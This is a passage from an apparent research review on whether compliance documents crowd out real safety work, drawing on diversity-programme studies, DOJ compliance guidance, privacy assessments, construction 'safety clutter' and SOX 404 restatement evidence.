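Much of the evidence comes from Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* They surveyed workplaces about when each had adopted seven kinds of diversity programme, and combined the answers with the annual reports on staff by race and sex that larger private employers must file with the government. The final sample covered 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data for each. They compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, allowing for national trends and for changes in factors such as its size and labour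 pool. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between employers, such as a long-standing commitment to equality.

The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group after a workplace adopted a programme.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
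| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |
| Networking groups | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training for managers | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |

The top three programmes all make a particular person or group responsible for progress. Training, which 39% of the workplaces used by 2002, had no measurable effect for two groups and was followed by a small decline for the third. Training gave better results for white women where the employer had also made someone responsible. The gains were modest in absolute terms. With a committee in place, black women's estimated share of management rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, and white women's from 23% to 26%.

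The affirmative action plan is the most interesting case for buyers and sellers of templates because it is a document. Under the federal rules in force at the time, a government contractor's plan had to compare its workforce with the available labour each year and set goals and a timetable. The contractor also had to put an official with real authority in charge, and the government could review its compliance. Employers almost never met their written goals, yet the plans were followed by gains for two of the three groups. Ordinary personnel paperwork did worse, as each additional formal policy, such as written hiring rules, job descriptions or performance ratings, was associated with odds about 1.5% lower for black women and black men. Kalev and colleagues included those policies just as a control, so that figure is only suggestive.

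These results only partly overlap with what judges credited. The seven programmes did not include antidiscrimination statements or grievance procedures, which courts often credited. Dobbin and Kalev count grievance procedures among the bureaucratic controls that they say tend to backfire because managers resent them. If they are right, a policy can do harm without taking up anyone's time, which is a different problem from crowding out other work.

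The before-and-after design may also overstate the best results. If a new chief executive who cared about equality set up a committee and promoted more women in the same year, the committee would get the credit. The survey recorded whether a programme existed, but not how good it was. It also relied on personnel managers to date decisions that were sometimes decades old, though the findings held up when the researchers used only the years from 1990. A change in who becomes a manager is a rough measure of discrimination, especially as the government's data put everyone above first-line supervisor in one category.

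After a workplace faced a discrimination lawsuit, the odds of a manager being a white woman were 15% higher, with smaller increases for black women and black men. If employers can defeat such lawsuits with an unexamined policy, that may weaken one of the pressures that did change who got promoted.

### The prosecutors' test

In June 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, sent US prosecutors a memorandum on when to charge a company with a crime. It told them to find out whether a compliance programme was merely a "paper program" or whether the company had designed and implemented it effectively. The Justice Department later added the phrase to its manual for prosecutors. A good programme can help a company avoid charges or reduce its fine.

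The department's Criminal Division turned the idea into a long list of questions, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, first published in 2017. The September 2024 edition groups them under three headings: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors ask how the company identified its risks and whether the programme fits them. A company that had bought a template and changed only the name would struggle to answer. Prosecutors also ask whether compliance staff can get the data they need, and whether anyone looked for the root cause of earlier misconduct.

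The 2024 edition of the US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* added questions about artificial intelligence. Prosecutors are to ask how a company assesses the way AI affects its ability to obey the law, how it guards against deliberate misuse by staff, whether it checks that its systems work as intended, and what standard of human decision-making it uses to judge an AI system's output. These questions are about crime, so a company could answer all of them well and still sell a dangerous model that broke no criminal law.

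Prosecutors have some advantages over the judges in the discrimination cases. They usually open a case because somebody has already broken the law, so they know that the programme failed at least once. They can also demand internal records that a dismissed employee might never see. It is harder to establish whether they use these advantages.

In 2012 the Justice Department declined to charge Morgan Stanley after Garth Peterson, a former managing director in China, pleaded guilty to conspiring to evade the bank's internal controls. The department's announcement noted that the bank had trained Peterson on the anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him to comply at least 35 times. The training and reminders did not stop him. They may also have counted for little in the decision not to charge the bank, because the announcement credited it with random audits and checks on payments, and the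 bank had reported the matter itself.

Sentencing figures suggest otherwise. The US Sentencing Commission, in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), reported that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had earned a lower culpability score for an effective compliance programme. About 90% had no programme. The low number of reduced scores could mean that the standard is very strict, or that prosecutors had already spared companies whose programmes looked convincing, whether or not they worked in practice. Prosecutors seldom publish their reasons for not bringing charges, so outsiders cannot sample those decisions as Edelman and colleagues sampled judges' opinions.

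## Interviews, observation and time surveys inside organisations

Researchers have interviewed staff and watched them work to find out what they do with a compliance programme, mostly in data privacy and industrial safety. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether compliance work displaces safety work, because court opinions and sentencing figures show only how outsiders judge a programme. However, the findings depend a good deal on whom the researchers asked.

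### How privacy duties became checklists

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) applied Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity to companies that handle personal data. Over 20 months he interviewed privacy staff, lawyers and engineers who design products. At industry conferences he met others who worked in fields from aerospace to retail. He also questioned vendor executives and watched demonstrations of their software.

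The GDPR requires companies to protect data "by design and by default" but gives little detail on how. Companies have to turn that requirement into instructions for engineers, and people at three large US technology companies told Waldman that checklists were a common way to do it. A senior privacy manager said they help people "simplify responsibilities". A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees had the impression that the privacy team, whose job was to audit new designs, didn't really want to get in the way.

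The meaning of "risk" also shifted. All the privacy professionals and lawyers Waldman asked knew that the GDPR is about risks to the people whose data a company holds. But a deputy general counsel said many programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. An assessment meant to find harm to customers then becomes evidence for the company's defence. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us".

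The answers behind that figure show one motive for the paperwork, but not whether it had any other use. The GDPR requires companies to keep records, and someone who keeps a log for the lawyers may also use it to find faults.

Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, including observation of engineers at work. In an interview with Daniel Solove, a law professor who also runs a privacy training business, Waldman described two companies that had reduced the privacy impact assessment to a small chart on engineers' desks. At one, engineers had instructions to "just check 'no'" in every box. The staff who wrote the chart told Waldman they had to make things easy for engineers who don't understand privacy.

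A form like that displaces very little work by itself, because ticking "no" takes a minute. It could do harm if engineers treat it as permission to stop thinking about privacy, as the remark about checked boxes suggests some did.

A better candidate for crowding out is a privacy team that Waldman spent more than a week with at a medium-sized technology company. The team was very busy and produced many reports, policies and impact assessments, nearly all of them about giving customers more choices. Its members had the skills to examine what the company's products did with data, but their "comprehensive" review of those products covered only privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. When they explained why they had gone into privacy work, they had a much broader idea of what it involved.

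Even in this case, it is hard to say what the privacy team would have done without the paperwork. Waldman mostly blames executives, who he says set the agenda for privacy teams, move budgets elsewhere and keep the teams apart from product designers. If he is right, cutting the paperwork might have left this team with a smaller budget and no more influence.

### What the vendors' products did

Waldman told Solove that vendors sell compliance forms that are "a kind of Mad Libs for privacy". The forms are more than half complete when the customer gets them, and a compliance officer adds a few details. Other products automate record keeping, which continues whether or not the company changes what it does with data.

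In ProMarket, Waldman gave examples of the marketing. JLINC Labs, which had 13 employees, none of them lawyers, said its technology "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation", a claim nobody could check. FairWarning, which sells to healthcare providers, said more precisely that its programme fully addressed five elements of a HIPAA audit protocol and partly addressed 26 more. A hospital could check that claim against the protocol and see what was left to do.

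For *Unpacking Expertise in the Privacy Tech Industry* (2024), Grover conducted 29 interviews and spent 18 days observing industry conferences, and found that even the people who build privacy tech products may not know whether the products work. One senior developer felt unable to certify that the company's products complied with the law, because the products send requests to other companies' systems and what happens there is "completely opaque to us".

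An executive at another privacy technology company told Grover that her clients' biggest problem was "translation error" between privacy managers and software developers. She wanted to automate the translation so that the two groups would have less need to talk. Grover thinks this removes a chance for scrutiny. In the economic model, *k* may be negative here, meaning that the documents and the safety work help each other. If a privacy manager would discover a problem by asking a developer where the data goes, software that replaces the conversation prevents that discovery. But many such conversations are probably tedious, and Grover's interviews can't show how often one reveals a problem.

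### Privacy officers with real influence

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley professors, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They conducted more than 100 interviews in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the UK with chief privacy officers, engineers at the same companies, regulators and others. They told Solove that the leading American and German companies had privacy officers with high status and access to the board. These companies also placed privacy specialists inside business units, where they could raise problems while a product was still in development.

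Bamberger and Mulligan approvingly called this spreading of responsibility the "managerialization" of privacy. Edelman and Waldman use the same word to describe how business priorities weaken a law.

Bamberger and Mulligan's best example is Yahoo, which in 2004 gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later, the company fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customer data. Bamberger and Mulligan say the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money and set up a human rights programme. The company had also gone through lawsuits and a congressional hearing, so its executives had other reasons to behave differently. Still, if the new staff and programme helped Yahoo resist, it is hard to call them empty symbols.

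Some practitioners also reject Waldman's account. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen*, the privacy lawyer Al Gidari said internal assessments "work really well" because people lose their jobs or go to jail if they don't. Gidari had represented Google when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated it in 2011, so he had seen such processes from the inside and had a professional interest in defending them. He also said penalties should be much higher, which somewhat weakens his argument. Facebook's share price rose after the FTC fined it $5 billion.

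The FTC's settlement with Google required an outside assessor to report on the company's privacy programme about every two years. Waldman read a redacted copy of the first report, from 2012, and found that its conclusions rested almost entirely on Google's own statements. Gidari answers that nobody could formally audit dozens of products regularly. That may be true, but it is no reason to think that an assessor who relies on the company's answers will find what the company has missed.

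### Why the interviews disagree

Sampling probably explains much of the difference. For their first American study, reported in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom peers had named as industry leaders, and they looked for leaders in the European countries too. Companies that their peers admire are likely to have better programmes than most. A chief privacy officer also has the most reason to describe the programme favourably.

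Waldman also talked to prominent people, but recruited some of his engineers at engineering conferences and through mailing lists. Several had left the companies they described. An engineer may see one page of an assessment that took the privacy team a month, and a former employee may mostly remember the bad parts of the job. The two accounts could both be accurate, even about the same company. Waldman found that privacy officers often thought of privacy in terms of customers' trust, while many engineers thought of it as giving users choices and made decisions as they came up.

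Sampling can't explain all of these findings, though. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for leaders in all five countries and still heard about a box-ticking approach to privacy in France and Spain. Their method could find empty compliance, which makes their more positive reports from Germany and the United States more believable. The differences between countries also suggest that similar laws can produce different practices, since the four European countries shared a legal framework.

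The two sides also judged success differently. Bamberger and Mulligan count it as progress when a privacy officer holds a position close to the board. Waldman told Solove that the only way to know whether a programme works is to look at its results, and he doubts that any programme run by a company's own employees could hold the company to account. Solove partly disagrees and thinks privacy programmes are generally good.

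### What people who do the assessments say now

Most of those interviews took place before the GDPR applied or soon after. In early 2025, for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 consultants, lawyers, data protection officers and others from 17 countries who carry out or check privacy assessments. They found participants through their own contacts and by referral, so this is not a random sample either, but they asked for relevant experience rather than a reputation as a leader.

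Of the 24 people who discussed how thorough the assessments were, 11 described their own approach as detailed, while 12 used a lightweight version or had seen others use one. Some of those who had seen a lightweight version compared it to ticking boxes. Interviewees mentioned the French data protection authority's method and software more often than any other tool. One thought it useful for people who had no template of their own, another found it overcomplicated, and a third saw it as a box-ticking exercise.

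The complaints were often about how a template was written. Many companies start with a short questionnaire to decide whether they need a full assessment. An American consultant warned that if the questionnaire only asks whether a project uses personal data, a team can answer no and avoid the assessment, even when it does. Asking separately about names, biometric data and so on makes that harder. A designer quoted in *PrivacyMotiv* (2025), a study of 16 design practitioners, described a team's privacy checklist as neither specific nor comprehensive.

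Several interviewees also told Wairimu and colleagues that assessments often come too late, as an afterthought when the product is already difficult to change. Eleven said they rarely or never consult the people whose data is at stake, while five said they do. Large software suppliers save their customers time by giving them assessments of the suppliers' own products, though the American consultant thought vendors often keep these vague on purpose.

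Not everyone wanted fewer templates. Fourteen of the 26 used methods they had developed themselves, and two people asked for more standardisation, one of them for a single, clearly explained template. By contrast, a privacy engineer who had done more than 300 assessments preferred threat modelling, which means working out how a system could expose or misuse people's data. The engineer complained that assessments "don't necessarily get to the real problem". This is about as close as the interviews come to a specialist saying that the time would be better spent elsewhere.

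Privacy officers are now taking on AI as well. Bamberger and Mulligan predicted in 2015 that they would become responsible for machine learning and fairness, and two of the 26 people in the 2025 interviews had "AI governance" in their job titles. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, in addition to the privacy assessment. Wairimu and colleagues found interest in building the new assessment on the privacy one or combining the two, but also worries about "assessment fatigue". A combined form would avoid asking the same questions twice, but any bad habits from privacy work, such as starting after the design is finished, would carry over.

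### Safety clutter

Researchers in industrial safety have studied a similar problem on building sites and in other dangerous workplaces. According to Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?*, Drew Rae and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do nothing for the safety of operational work.

Rae and colleagues described three ways clutter builds up. An organisation may do the same check twice under different names. It may apply a rule too widely, for instance by making office staff follow procedures written for high-risk field work. Or it may specify a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a bureaucratic task. Clutter tends to stay because people have a reason to add procedures after an accident but rarely have an occasion to remove them. Templates seem especially prone to applying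 rules too widely, since each is written for many workplaces.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "safety work" to mean everything an organisation does to manage safety, whether or not it makes anyone safer, and distinguish it from the prevention of injuries. They argue that safety work is largely a performance, which may help prevent injuries but also serves other purposes. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, observed the safety professionals employed to do this work. These professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety, and found it difficult within their organisations to work on physical hazards. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve.

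That is evidence that safety professionals' work differs from what their job title suggests, but it does not show that templates are the cause. Provan and colleagues also found that line managers' objectives took priority over the safety professionals' advice. A safety adviser whom managers overrule might turn to paperwork because it is the only part of the job the adviser controls.

The most detailed recent fieldwork comes from construction. In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups of about seven hours each with 29 experienced safety practitioners. One researcher also spent about 200 hours on 11 active building sites, staying with crews for full shifts. Workers in a pilot had found it hard to discuss clutter in the abstract, so the researcher asked crews what their current task was for, how many steps and approvals it took, and which parts seemed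 pointless.

Raheemy and colleagues concluded that clutter is usually a wasteful part of an activity rather than the whole activity. Most types they identified were useful efforts that had become excessive, irrelevant to the job or too hard to access. A smaller group had little value in any form. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary from an Australian professional body, gives the example of treating the overall recorded injury rate as a reliable guide to the risk of serious injuries. It also quotes a safety coordinator whose company still had a "generic and outdated" policy that "does not match what we actually do now".

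The distinction matters when cutting paperwork, because a site could safely drop a useless statistic but might lose a real protection if it dropped a badly designed permit for dangerous work. Raheemy and colleagues warn of this risk. They also say that more evidence is needed to show that clutter causes serious injuries, but they think it clearly uses up capacity that could go into preventing them.

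Raheemy and colleagues rely heavily on practitioners' opinions about what is useful. People on site can easily tell that a form is repetitive, but they are less able to judge a precaution against a rare accident, because it will seem pointless on nearly every day they take it. In an earlier questionnaire that the researchers cite, construction workers ranked safety audits as unimportant, which could mean that the audits were useless or that the workers couldn't see their benefits.

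In 2019, the Australian water utility Logan Water and its contractor Downer ran a trial that reviewed five safety procedures, including inductions, work permits and the "Stop Think Act Review" cards used on site. According to the Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, the trial found that the cards wasted time and attention, and recommended abandoning them. It also recommended removing generic content from inductions and pre-start meetings. Permits were strongly associated with clutter, but the trial concluded that they were useful in some situations.

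### Counting the hours

According to earlier work by Rae and Provan, summarised by Raheemy and colleagues, administrative tasks take up a considerable share of the effort organisations put into managing safety, and that share has grown. It is still unresolved whether those tasks help or hinder accident prevention.

Surveys that ask security chiefs how much of their team's week goes on compliance don't show how much of that time is also safety work. If a team of four reports spending 40 hours a week on compliance, some of those hours may go into testing backups, which improves safety and also satisfies an auditor. Others may go into copying the same answers into six customers' questionnaires. It also matters who paid for the survey, because a company that sells compliance automation software has an interest in a large number.

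Some hours of pure form-filling take nothing away from safety work, because without the rule the company might have employed three people instead of four. The GDPR created many privacy jobs by requiring some organisations to appoint a data protection officer. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove of an estimate that Europe would need 20,000 new privacy officers within three years. A time survey would record much of these officers' week as compliance, but many of them would have had no privacy job without the regulation.

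## Company accounts and restatements: the evidence on SOX

Surveys of working hours can show how much time compliance takes, but accounting also has a public measure of results. A company that finds a significant error in its published accounts has to issue a public correction, called a restatement. Researchers can therefore compare what a company and its auditor said about its internal controls with the errors later found in its accounts. Safety work here means whatever keeps errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as checking the sales ledger against the bank statements every month.

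Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) also suits the question because it added mostly paperwork, in the form of assessments and attestations, to the duty to maintain adequate controls. American companies of all sizes already had that duty, which the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 had reinforced.

Before its collapse, Enron had published the kind of report that section 404 would later require. Palmrose (2010), in *Balancing the Costs and Benefits of Auditing and Financial Reporting Regulation Post-SOX*, notes that Enron's managers reported on the effectiveness of their controls in the late 1990s and in 2000, with an auditor's attestation. Almost no other listed company outside banking did this voluntarily. Enron's case shows that an auditor's attestation was no guarantee against fraud, but one case can't show that attestation is useless, and auditors didn't yet face inspections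 by their oversight board, the PCAOB.

### Two standards for the same audit

The PCAOB issued its first rules for these audits, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), in March 2004. AS 2 gave detailed instructions for examining a company's controls, including how to follow transactions through its systems and how many of its locations to cover. It also limited how far auditors could rely on other people's work or on what they had learned in earlier audits.

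AS 2 was written for auditors, but managers ended up following it too. The SEC had told managers to assess their controls without telling them how to do it, what evidence they needed or what records to keep. It referred them to the auditing literature for the definition of a material weakness. AS 2 also required auditors to evaluate how managers had carried out their assessment, so a manager who didn't follow the standard risked an argument with the auditor. Palmrose, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC from 2006 to 2008, writes that this contributed to auditors "actually driving management evaluation processes".

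Companies used AS 2 as a template, although nobody presented it as one. COSO, the private body behind the most widely used framework for internal control, published guidance for smaller companies in July 2006 at the request of the SEC's chief accountant. SEC staff promoted it, but Palmrose says it never caught on. Managers evidently cared more about the document their auditors used than about guidance written for companies.

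Companies complained about the cost, and by 2006 the PCAOB was planning to revise AS 2. When an adviser asked why, a staff member answered, "To keep it from collapsing under its own weight." Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS 5) replaced AS 2 in 2007. It dropped procedures the board considered unnecessary and let auditors focus on the areas where a significant error was most likely.

The SEC issued its own guidance for managers in the same year. For small companies, its staff reduced the guidance to two questions: do employees know what they have to do to get the accounts right, and how does the manager know they did it? Palmrose says the staff refused to support any change that saved money by making the assessments or audits less effective.

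### What happened when the rules became lighter

The switch from AS 2 to AS 5 offers a test of the crowding-out theory. If AS 2's paperwork had been taking time away from useful work on controls, the controls should have improved after AS 5 removed much of that paperwork.

Schroeder and Shepardson (2016), in *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control*, found the opposite. Control audits brought some improvement at first, but after the 2007 change, the quality of controls got worse at companies that had these audits, relative to companies that didn't.

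Nobody outside a company can observe the quality of its controls, so Schroeder and Shepardson used an indirect measure based on accruals. These are the parts of profit that depend on money a company has earned but not yet received, or owes but hasn't yet paid. Suppose a company ships $1 million of goods in December and expects customers to pay all but $30,000 of that. If its controls are poor, it may count a shipment twice or overlook a customer who has stopped paying, and its accruals will poorly predict the cash it eventually collects.

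An auditor may correct such mistakes before the annual accounts come out, which would make the company's own controls look better than they are. Schroeder and Shepardson therefore looked at later quarterly reports, which are unaudited. Any lasting improvement from an audit of controls should show up there.

The measure is imperfect because accruals also become harder to estimate when business is volatile, and a financial crisis followed soon after the change in standards. The comparison group changed at almost the same time. Small companies, which didn't need an auditor's opinion on their controls, had to start assessing those controls themselves each year, beginning with financial years ending on or after December 15, 2007. If those assessments improved their controls, the audited companies would look worse by comparison without having got worse. But Schroeder and Shepardson found little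 evidence that managers' assessments affect the quality of controls, which makes this explanation less likely.

The result counts against the idea that lighter rules free people to do more useful work, at least if nothing else pushes them to do it. In the multitask model, it could mean that the documents had been helping the safety work, or that the reward for good controls fell along with the paperwork. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In 2006 the PCAOB announced that its inspectors would check whether auditors had made their work cheaper. Palmrose thinks the regulators were wrong to focus on efficiency in this way. In 2013 the board disclosed that 15% of the control audits it had inspected were ineffective.

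A less gloomy explanation is that the first few years brought gains that no later standard could repeat. Palmrose points out that some of the early spending paid for "deferred maintenance", meaning repairs to controls that companies had neglected.

Some audits also became more burdensome over time. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The committee member blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

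### The warnings that investors did not get

A report on internal controls is meant to warn investors before the accounts turn out to be wrong. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, checked how often these reports gave that warning. They took companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, then read the control reports that had accompanied the original accounts. Every company in the sample had a weakness to report, so if its report disclosed none, the company had either missed the weakness or concealed it.

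Only 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest, and their auditors, had said the controls were effective. The share reporting a weakness also fell over time. Rice and Weber suggest that companies may have been reporting fewer of the weaknesses they had, so the fall in the total number reported since the early years of SOX may not show that the rule was working.

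Incentives seem to have affected whether companies reported their weaknesses. Companies that needed to raise money were less likely to report one, as were larger companies and those that paid their auditor more for non-audit services. Companies were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, if they had recently changed auditors, or if they had new managers, who could blame the weakness on their predecessors.

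Clients of the largest audit firms were also less likely to report a weakness, but Rice and Weber treat this finding with caution. Auditors help decide whether incorrect accounts get published. If the big firms catch most errors before publication, the few that get through may be unusually hard to spot. A sample of companies that restated also can't show how well the reports work at companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement.

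GAO cites a later study, from 2023, with a similar figure. Among companies that had to restate their accounts, 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised once the problem was public.

GAO's review also contains conflicting evidence on how well the warnings predict fraud or restatements. A 2017 study found that a material weakness predicted that a fraud would be revealed within three years, although auditors had reported a material weakness before only 36 of the 127 frauds. A 2024 report from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, found that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements.

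### Penalties for candour

Rice and Weber, with Biyu Wu, then studied what happened to companies that had warned of weak controls before restating their accounts. Their study *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) covers 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had disclosed a material weakness beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak all along.

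One would expect the law to treat the silent companies more harshly, since they had failed to report something they were supposed to report. Instead, the companies that had given a warning were generally more likely to suffer afterwards. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press release from the body that published the study, gives these estimates:

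| Consequence after a restatement | How much more likely if the company had disclosed a weakness |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | about 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Departure of the chief executive or finance chief | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

The estimates control for the size and duration of the error and the share price reaction. The pattern also held in cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting. Rice, Weber and Wu think the likely reason is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. The disclosure may also help the SEC pick cases it can win.

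Disclosure may still be a good choice overall, because a company that discloses a weakness and repairs it before it causes an error never has to restate and so never enters the sample. But an executive who expects a restatement anyway has a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses, or not to look very hard for them. Coglianese and Lazer described the same problem with required planning. In this case the document works against safety because it is informative, whereas a generic report that admits nothing would be safer for the executive who signs it.

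### Small companies without the auditor's opinion

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates the savings and costs between 2007 and 2014 of exempting companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares.

Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls were effective and did not fix the problems, which Ge and colleagues estimate reduced operating performance by $719 million. The failure to disclose the weak controls also delayed a $935 million fall in these companies' market value.

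Adding the last two figures together would overstate the cost of the exemption. The fall in value would have come sooner if investors had known the truth, so much of the $935 million is a transfer from people who bought the shares too early to people who sold them in time. The $719 million is a better measure of harm and is still nearly twice the savings. But bad management could cause both the weak controls and the poor results, so it is hard to isolate the effect of leaving a control unrepaired. The savings also leave out the time company staff would have spent with the auditors.

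Every exempt company saved the cost of the audit, while the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported. A typical exempt company could therefore be right that the audit would have been a waste of money. But without some check, investors can't easily tell such companies from the ones that misreport.

The evidence on crowding out comes from what exempt companies did with the money and time they saved. GAO cites research that newly listed companies with the exemption invested more in research and development. One biotechnology company expected to save about $1 million in 2020 and planned to spend it on research. But several audit committee members told GAO that the exemption gave small companies preparing to go public more time to develop their controls. That would be a clear case of less paperwork leading to more safety work, but it rests on a few interviews, and estimates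 by Ge and colleagues suggest that many exempt companies left their controls as they were.

The evidence from restatement rates is less clear. The figures below, from an SEC analysis that GAO reproduces, show the share of companies that had to correct a material error in an average year from 2014 to 2016.

| Type of company | Auditor's opinion on controls | Share restating |
|---|---|---|
| Established, under $75 million of public shares | Not required | 2.5% |
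| Established, $75 million to $700 million | Required | 2.7% |
| Established, $700 million or more | Required | 1.5% |
| Newly listed "emerging growth" companies | Not required | 4.0% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, and their restatement rates are almost the same. This doesn't necessarily mean that the auditor's opinion makes no difference, because companies restate only the errors that somebody finds. An auditor who tests the controls may uncover mistakes that would stay hidden at an exempt company, so exempt companies could have more errors despite restating at a similar rate. The high rate in the last row may be due more to the companies' youth than to the exemption.

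Exempt companies accounted for 62% of restatements in 2023 but made up 49% of all companies that file reports, according to SEC officials. GAO also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and a material weakness, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). GAO warns that the sample does not represent all companies. The gap is also weak evidence by itself, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven in groups this small.

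### Copied codes of ethics

None of these studies compares companies that used a template with companies that wrote their own documents. The closest thing to direct evidence on templates comes from a different part of SOX, section 406, which requires companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their senior financial officers and, if not, why not.

The SEC thought that codes of ethics "do, and should, vary from company to company". Forster, Loughran and McDonald (2009), in *Commonality in Codes of Ethics*, used software to compare the wording of codes from companies in the S&P 500 index and from a separate sample of small companies. They found that the codes shared a substantial number of sentences and that a few were essentially identical.

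Some copying is harmless. A sentence that forbids insider trading describes the same law everywhere, and a company that rewrites it to be original may introduce a mistake. Forster and colleagues accept that legal writing often requires duplication, but they argue a company should write its own statement of values. They also found signs that small companies were under pressure to conform, which fits the theory that organisations copy whatever outsiders expect to see.

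The study supports Dobbin's complaint that the codes companies bought after SOX were generic. It can't show whether they were also toothless, as he claimed, because it measured the codes' wording and didn't compare the conduct of executives with copied and original codes. It also doesn't show what the copying displaced. A small company that copied its code in an afternoon may have saved a week of drafting, or may have skipped the only discussion its managers would have had about conflicts of interest. Researchers could look for differences in conduct by checking whether companies with more copied text later had more restatements or enforcement actions, after allowing for size and industry.

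### The SEC's plan to exempt most companies

The SEC's proposal of May 2026 would keep the attestation requirement only for companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years of public reports, about 19% of companies. Perry, Walsh and colleagues (2026) report in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* that around 60% of the companies that now need an auditor's opinion on their controls would no longer need one. Managers at those companies would still have to assess the controls, and auditors would still audit the accounts.

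The SEC's proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), says that attestation makes managers' reports more reliable and may reveal a material weakness that managers missed or played down. But the SEC believes that the savings would justify any loss of assurance, partly because lower costs may persuade more companies to go public and stay public. The number of companies filing domestic reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024.

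Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC in July opposing the plan in its current form, considers the evidence for that argument mixed at best. Several studies attribute the decline in small companies going public mainly to other causes, such as large investors' preferences. He also objects to the five-year rule, which would exempt GE Vernova because it separated from General Electric too recently. GE Vernova has about 75,000 employees and $144 billion of publicly held shares, and its auditor already gives an opinion on its controls.

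The SEC and Georgiev also disagree about how to measure what investors would lose. The SEC points out that the companies still subject to the full rules would account for about 93.5% of the market's publicly held shares by value. Georgiev replies that this measure makes sense only for an investor who owns a bit of every company, whereas disclosure law has traditionally treated each company separately. Ge and colleagues' estimates for small companies give his objection some support, because the losses were concentrated among the shareholders of a minority of companies.

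Congress defined the permanent exemption for small companies using the SEC's own categories of company. The SEC now proposes to redraw those categories, which would extend the exemption to far larger companies without a new law. Georgiev doubts that Congress gave the SEC that much authority.

Auditors have defended the attestation requirement. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) supports simpler filer categories but calls attestation an important part of the capital markets. Palmrose wrote in 2010 that the profession's support for section 404 already looked self-serving because section 404 brought auditors revenue. That is a reason to check the auditors' arguments carefully, but the studies by Schroeder and Shepardson and by Ge and colleagues don't rely on auditors' claims.

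The research doesn't settle the matter. Supporters of the plan can point out that about two-thirds of companies with weak controls gave no warning even when they had to report on those controls. Opponents can answer that exempt companies appear to leave weaknesses unrepaired. The best estimate of the cost of an exemption comes from companies with less than $75 million of public shares, and a company worth $1.5 billion may behave differently. It probably has better accounting staff and more analysts watching it, but its shareholders have more to lose.

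The comment period ended on July 20, 2026. The SEC's public file on the proposal, *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026), lists a meeting with an outside group as late as November 9, and the proposal appears to still be pending.

If the SEC adopts it, researchers will get a much larger test than the 2007 change gave them. They could follow companies on either side of the $2 billion line before and after the rule takes effect, to see whether those that lose the requirement repair fewer weaknesses. Some companies may keep paying for the auditor's opinion because investors want it, and these will probably have the best controls. A fair test would therefore have to group companies by whether they were allowed to drop the opinion, not by whether they did.

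## Government audits and breach records: the evidence on HIPAA

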